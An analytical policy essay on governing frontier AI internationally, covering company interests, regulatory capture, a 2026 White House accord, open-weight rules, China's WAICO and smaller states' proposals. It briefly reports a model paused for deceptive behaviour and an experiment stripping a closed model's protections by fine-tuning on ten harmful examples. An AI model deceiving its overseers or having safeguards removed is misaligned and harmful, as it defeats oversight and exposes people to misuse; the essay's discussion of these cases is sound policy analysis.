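A rule on AI can help a government and hurt its companies, or the other way round. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, American nuclear companies had little independence from their government. They needed a licence to run a reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission owned the enriched uranium inside it. Today private companies own the frontier models, employ most of the people who understand them and hold much of the test data. An oversight body would depend for information on the companies it was trying to regulate.

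### Company and government interests

A leading developer suffers when any rival overtakes it, whereas the US government worries mainly about foreign rivals. If every OpenAI customer moved to Google, the United States would still be as far ahead of China. OpenAI therefore has more reason than its government to want rules that bind American competitors as well as foreign ones.

Companies also want to sell abroad, which the government may forbid. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American controls on chip exports to China "a failure". The controls had cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, a loss the government was willing to accept for the sake of security. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also cut off paying customers.

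Sometimes the company wants tighter limits than the government does. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Anthropic resisted pressure to remove protections from its technology. The two sides also differ on speed. Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Amodei had called for a slower pace three weeks before Trump announced the force.

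The companies also disagree among themselves. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk want safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most developers, so a limit on training could reduce its sales even if the limit protected the developers from each other.

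### What the leading developers could gain

One set of rules can be cheaper than many, even if it is strict. Suppose a developer works under ten sets of rules and spends $5 million a year on each. A single standard that cost $20 million a year would save it $30 million. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) raises a similar concern about state laws, defending a December 2025 order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Lehane adds that a patchwork of laws takes resources away from safety, especially at small companies. But an international standard saves money only if governments drop their own rules, because otherwise developers have to comply with both.

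A single standard may still favour large companies. In the same invented example, the $20 million cost is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year, 4 per cent for one earning $500 million and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. The draft federal bill would protect the smallest developers by exempting those with revenue below $500 million, but a company just above that threshold would still pay about a hundred times the share of revenue that the largest one pays.

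Nuclear regulation imposes real costs, but regulators can adjust them. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval, although some of that money paid for engineering it needed anyway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used to charge every power reactor the same annual fee. In 2016, before anyone had built a small reactor under the new designs, it created a sliding scale of lower fees for them. The full fee is now about $5 million a year.

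Common rules could also protect a cautious developer from losing customers to less cautious rivals. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception. Its competitors were free to release their own models. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer 10 units of revenue from late sales, plus another 20 if customers switch to a rival that does not wait. A rule that made both wait would reduce the developer's loss from 30 to 10. A national rule cannot do this when the rival is foreign, so developers have a commercial reason to want an international one.

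### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, since a good rule can also be profitable. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for evidence that the industry pushed for a policy change, that the policy changed as a result and that the change harmed the public.

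Japan before the Fukushima accident meets that test. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident called the relationship between the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, a typical case of regulatory capture. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators had told power companies that they did not have to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. When the tsunami cut off the plant's electricity in 2011, the reactors lost their cooling.

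The evidence from AI policy is weaker. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents published by TIME. As OpenAI had wanted, the European Parliament later chose not to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, and the Parliament added separate duties for the developers of such models. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, and 15 of them described agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. The interviews reflect experts' concerns but don't measure how often that influence harms the public.

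The government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which officials completed by 1 August 2026, is better evidence of privileged access. Officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a briefing but would not say whether they would publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it to write a law. An oversight body that briefed only the largest developers would give them the same advantage in every member country.

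### Which constraints the companies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed rules that would place some burden on them. The table compares their proposals with the agreement both companies signed at the White House.

| Constraint | OpenAI (Lehane, July 2026) | Anthropic (Amodei's essays, 2026) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes, required by law | Yes, by evaluators with the same access as employees | Yes, voluntary |
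| Delayed releases | Federal testing, but no stated power to block a model | Government may block a model that fails | Not mentioned |
| Limits on training | Not mentioned | Speed limits on AI that builds better AI | Not mentioned |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, by the evaluators | Not mentioned |
| Liability for harm | Not mentioned | Not among his three steps for slowing down | Not mentioned |

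Lehane also accepts security standards and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI has separately promised to support international decisions on when to slow down, so leaving out training limits in July does not mean it rejects them. But accepting an audit commits a company to little until somebody defines what the auditor must check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's plan for a federal law depend on prerequisites the plan does not state.

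Liability is the missing item. An audit costs a large developer a predictable sum, whereas a court could order it to pay for all the damage its model caused. Nuclear companies faced the same problem. General Electric threatened to leave the business unless the government limited its liability, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The act capped the total payout for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. A government study that year had estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

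The Vienna Convention of 1963, which states negotiated through the IAEA, then gave similar protection abroad. It makes only the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident and lets each state cap the amount. Reactor suppliers can therefore export with much less fear of being sued. An AI convention could do the same for developers by placing all liability on the businesses that use their models. The American plan of November 2026 to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents was a smaller step in the same direction.

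### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. As the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out, the accord describes four layers of control:

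1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

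Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated security agreements with foreign investors, criticizes the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out those words, the article argues, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment phrased that way. The signatories use "will" only once, to promise to meet regularly and write standards. The pact's firmest commitment therefore has the companies write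 standards, which an oversight body would otherwise do.

Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, an idea he traces to IAEA inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI had made that promise separately, and it is not part of the four layers. The arrangement also differs from the IAEA's more than he suggests, because a state can refuse an individual inspector but does not hire the inspectors or decide what they look for.

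Supporters think the accord is the best arrangement available. David Sacks called it "far better than waiting years for some international agreement", and in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways. Sacks is right that it was quick, but many of the same companies had made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023, and the safeguards they built did not prevent the break-ins of 2026. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the drafters already knew promises would not be enough.

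The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example of self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. Even so, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked once the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money. The institute sent its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

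No regulator enforces the accord. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and asks, among other things, whether somebody can obtain information, demand an explanation and impose consequences. He rates American regulation of medical devices as strong on this point because officials can order a recall. He rates voluntary promises by AI developers as the weakest design in his sample, though he notes that they are what governs the most capable models. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the accord is consistent with them, because its auditors report to a board committee and nobody outside the company can punish it for ignoring them.

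The accord's original text had no dates, but on 3 December officials met the companies and announced some. By the end of 2026 the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how they will put their controls in place. They "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The government can now ask whether the companies met a deadline, but the accord still gives it no authority to choose the auditors, read their reports or stop a release.

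Existing laws may give the promises more force. Arnold & Porter's lawyers warn that regulators could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, and that a listed company could face action for misleading investors. A promise to hire an auditor by a set date would be easier to enforce this way than a statement of belief about what companies should do. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive practices, was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers when they signed the accord. The accord added little to the US government's authority over these companies, which came from such powers and from export controls.

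It could have more effect on companies that did not sign. The text says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers, and that it may make sense to turn them into law. Even without a law, Arnold & Porter's lawyers write, customers may demand the same steps in their contracts, and insurers and courts may come to see them as normal practice. *Incumbent Advantage*, on the opinion blog AI Central, calls this regulatory capture, because the six companies would have written rules they already follow and smaller rivals would have to pay to comply. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in a later version of the Associated Press report, confirm only that the companies were already taking, or had promised, some of the steps.

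The charge of capture seems premature. AI Central itself notes that the companies had publicly asked for more than they signed, including binding federal oversight. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have gained more from a binding law than from a non-binding text. But if Congress or an oversight body copies the standards the six companies write in their meetings, the charge will be much stronger.

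### Restrictions on open-weight models

Leading developers would gain most from a rule that restricted open-weight models, which compete with their paid services and are free or cheap to use. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that such restrictions would concentrate power and could reduce safety. The argument starts from the shortage of computing power. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent.

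Most countries therefore cannot train a frontier model. They can adapt an open-weight model to run on the hardware they have, or send their data to a foreign company. If a rule made open-weight models unavailable, they would depend on foreign companies. Gomes expects some users to evade the rule by smuggling chips, downloading models unofficially or turning to suppliers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of how people use AI than they do now.

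He adds that closed models share the main weakness of open ones. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the protections from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples. They used OpenAI's own paid service, and the training cost less than 20 cents.

The main reply is that a company can respond to such an attack on a closed model by screening the examples customers submit, closing an account or repairing the flaw for everyone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and Gomes himself cites the British AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove such a model's protections in minutes. He accepts that the openness that gives countries independence also permits this misuse.

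His evidence for evasion is also indirect. American prosecutors uncovered a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI tools. Those tools include closed services such as ChatGPT, so the survey is weak evidence of what would happen if governments restricted open weights. His argument about dependence is stronger, because it follows from where the chips are located.

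Gomes would leave model weights open and put the checks in the chips, which would record or limit what they run. An international body with functions like the IAEA's would oversee the system. The leading developers would still face competition, but the system would not cover chips already in use, and small models can run on an ordinary computer. A body could reduce the damage to competition by restricting only the few open-weight models that give dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks. The leading developers should not choose which models to restrict, since each restriction would remove a free alternative to their own.

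## Would China and smaller states accept rules led by the United States?

Restricting open-weight models would achieve little without China's cooperation, because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest. China also has its own plans for governing AI, and many smaller states want to help write any rules they would have to follow.

### China's proposals

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. In it, China calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. China also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. American export controls are the obvious target, though the initiative does not name the United States. But China supports testing AI systems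 according to their risk and discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It therefore seems to object more to American leadership than to an oversight body.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, grew out of this policy. Its aims include international cooperation, wider access to AI technology and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These aims are closer to the IAEA's technical cooperation than to its inspections. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the 29 founders. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states.

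WAICO was still forming in late 2026. By November, 38 countries had signed the agreement and China had become the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it that month. Pakistan's foreign minister put the membership at about 50 and expected the governing council to first meet in mid-December, according to the Syrian news agency SANA. China's count of 38 is probably more reliable, because China keeps the official copy of the agreement and other governments notify it when they join.

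Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in October that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently, as quoted in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Such a right goes further than Altman's offer of access to American models. Some WAICO members also want hardware. At a meeting in Beijing, Iran's delegate called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can easily give away models but is short of advanced chips itself.

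China has not joined the calls for a slowdown. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei proposed limits on the pace of development, a journalist asked Guo about such calls from American technology leaders. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he answered that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone. He also said that safeguards should stop AI from getting out of control, and pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. Guo did not explicitly reject a slowdown, but he committed China only to safety measures that do not limit its pace of development.

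### China's rank under American-led standards

Chinese leaders have reason to suspect that American-led standards would keep their country in second place. One of the US testing centre's official tasks is to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and Trump opposes any guardrails that would put the United States behind China. Export controls add to the suspicion. Xi openly criticised limits on the sale of advanced semiconductors when he presented WAICO in July, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

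China reacted similarly to early nuclear agreements. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud meant to preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when the rules confirmed its status as a nuclear-weapon state. By then China had also opened its economy and wanted better relations abroad, so status was probably not its only reason for joining.

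Whether China accepts may also depend on the type of rule. A common ceiling would let China catch up, whereas slowing both countries equally would mean China takes longer to reach the United States' current level. China would therefore have more reason to accept a ceiling, while the United States would have more reason to prefer a speed limit. To get a speed limit, the United States might have to offer something in return, such as chips.

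American chips may be worth less to China than American negotiators hope. The United States already allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, as VOA notes. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese manufacturers. China will concede less for American chips as it makes more of its own.

China might still want other things from common standards. Its companies could sell models abroad more easily if foreign customers trusted the tests those models had passed. It also has an interest in learning about accidents in American laboratories and in keeping dangerous models away from criminals. A share in the leadership could also appeal to China, just as the prospect of political influence helped draw the Soviet Union into the IAEA negotiations.

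For now, each side wants the other to join an organisation of its own design. Lehane suggested a US-led body with China as a member. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little by making the offer, because the Trump administration opposes international control of AI and was unlikely to accept.

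### The US–China dialogue

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November but did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In the preparatory talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

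The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this promise. Bessent's account is evidence that the presidents discussed the subject, but it does not show which decisions the promise covers or whether China understands it the same way. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published an understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise is broader, but there is no agreed text to hold either side to.

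Talks, notification and binding standards require different things of a government. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to all three in their negotiations over nuclear weapons.

| Form of cooperation | What each government must do | American-Soviet example | US and China on AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Exchange views | Arms talks from 1969 | Dialogue agreed |
| Notification | Report certain events | 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents | Channel agreed, incidents undefined |
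| Binding standards | Limit or change what it builds | 1972 limits on missile launchers | None |

The United States and the Soviet Union went from opening talks to agreeing on limits for nuclear missiles in three years, but each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The United States and China have no comparably reliable way to check each other's AI training.

Governments may find it easier to agree on reporting accidents than on preventing them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months of the accident, states had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers prevention, took another eight years.

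A communication channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may also hesitate to report an AI incident if doing so would reveal a secret model or a weakness in its defences.

Exchanging test methods would take cooperation further, because each side would learn what the other considers dangerous and how it tests for those dangers. But a country could use a shared test and still release a model that failed. To turn the test into a binding standard, the two governments would have to agree on a pass mark and on what happens to models that fail. Kratsios has ruled out letting the dialogue develop into global governance.

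### The Finnish-Norwegian declaration

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration on frontier AI. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Ireland. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

In the official text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. The declaration creates no agency and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes. Two other accounts are less cautious.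 IPS Journal describes a proposal for an international agency to oversee frontier AI, and Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that UN members would work towards establishing one.

The sponsors' comments may explain the confusion. Støre compared the possible institution to the IAEA. Stubb said he would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because the UN was involved. His remarks appear in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which summarises a Politico report. The two leaders were aiming for an oversight body, but the other signatories committed only to exploring one.

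The declaration is firmer about companies, calling for mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. More than 30 countries now support it, according to Regroup Playbook.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, objects that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws on AI and computer attacks instead, with large fines or prison sentences, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could enforce these laws while also negotiating an agreement. Enforcement would be quicker, but it would not reach a laboratory in a country that chose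 not to act.

### Proposals from Singapore, Türkiye, Germany and Britain

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards on 26 September. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims and procedures first and negotiate firmer duties later. Biometric Update reports that Balakrishnan wants to start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations.

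This approach has had mixed results in environmental treaties. States signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and, with strong American support, agreed just two years later to cut the chemicals that damage it. They signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding limits on rich countries' emissions in 1997, but the United States never ratified them. Singapore's method would let negotiations begin without American agreement on the hardest questions, but the United States could still refuse to accept the final rules.

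Türkiye also proposed a UN convention, while Germany joined Singapore in calling for mandatory testing and incident reports. Britain prefers to work through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, and to make this the main focus of Britain's presidency.

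The G20 is a practical place to look for a compromise because it includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN. But it works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Britain has more expertise than most countries through its testing institute, but it may still find it hard to press Washington, since it had to win back its own early access to American models in October.

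### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies that give smaller states a place in the debate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society.

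The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there, and Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries develop their own AI skills and capacity, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, and the next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

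Neither body can inspect a model or bind a government. The panel can help by giving countries without frontier developers an assessment that does not come from Washington, Beijing or the companies. Biometric Update reports that the panel has described the Hugging Face attack as one of the clearest warnings so far of how humans could lose control of AI. But the panel will depend heavily on what developers and governments disclose about such incidents.

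### What smaller states can achieve without the leaders

Ireland's experience between 1958 and 1961 suggests that smaller states can put a danger on the UN's agenda and find wording that rivals can accept. They have already put the dangers of AI on the agenda. Finding acceptable wording is harder, because neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration. Ireland's resolutions led to a treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one.

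The smaller states are also asking more of the United States and China than Aiken asked of the nuclear powers, which could keep their arsenals under his proposal. Mandatory testing of frontier models would mostly burden American and Chinese companies, while most of the governments calling for it have few frontier developers of their own. The Irish precedent is therefore more encouraging for incident reports, which both leaders may want, than for tests that could delay their best models.

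Smaller states have some advantages that Ireland lacked. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its large market, and its AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable models. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need. These governments could require common tests at home without waiting for a treaty, although a developer could respond by delaying or withholding its models there.

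Smaller states can also seek commitments directly from AI companies. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Such pledges give smaller states a way to influence American developers while the US government rejects international rules, but they depend on the companies keeping their word and the US government not telling them to stop.

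### Joint development

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They argue that countries that rely on American or Chinese models risk losing access or having to accept poor terms, while those that avoid them risk falling behind.

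The economic case rests on fixed costs. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or ten do. Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

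Ten countries splitting the cost of the 2028 cluster equally would each pay about $2 billion, plus the continuing costs of research, electricity and newer chips. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The European Union plans five large centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. These would narrow the gap considerably if American capacity stayed the same, but it will grow because American companies are spending heavily on new data centres.

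Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would not have to match American spending, because DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending much less. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who left those countries for American laboratories and may not want to return.

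The proposal's weakest point is its chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, so the United States could refuse to let the partnership buy more. European governments could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return, but doing so would hurt both sides. Joint development would therefore reduce dependence on American models sooner than on American hardware. Even a model somewhat behind the frontier would help the partners in negotiations, since they could refuse poor terms without giving up advanced AI altogether.

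### Open-weight models and rival groups

Open-weight models offer a cheaper way to gain some independence. A government that downloads a Chinese model can keep running it on its own computers without the Chinese company's help, but it still depends on the company to release newer models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies not to publish weights once models become dangerous enough. That would leave users with ageing models while the companies' paid services improved. Licences can also restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes.

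The paper gives two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones: more than six months in its comparison of national strategies, but only three months for some capabilities. Either delay may be tolerable for translation or office work, but it would matter more to a government defending its networks against attacks by the newest models.

Smaller states can also join several groups instead of choosing between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO in Shanghai and two months later signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration. The United States has its own initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for AI and chips. A country with several possible suppliers can bargain for better terms from each, as India did when France replaced American fuel at Tarapur.

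This becomes harder if the groups adopt conflicting standards. A developer might have to test the same model twice, and a country could lose access to American chips for using Chinese equipment. Most countries have not yet had to choose between the groups. WAICO has so far emphasized access and cooperation more than detailed tests for frontier models, so its members could still adopt the same testing methods as countries outside it. They would probably do so more readily if a group that included China wrote those methods than if Washington wrote them alone.
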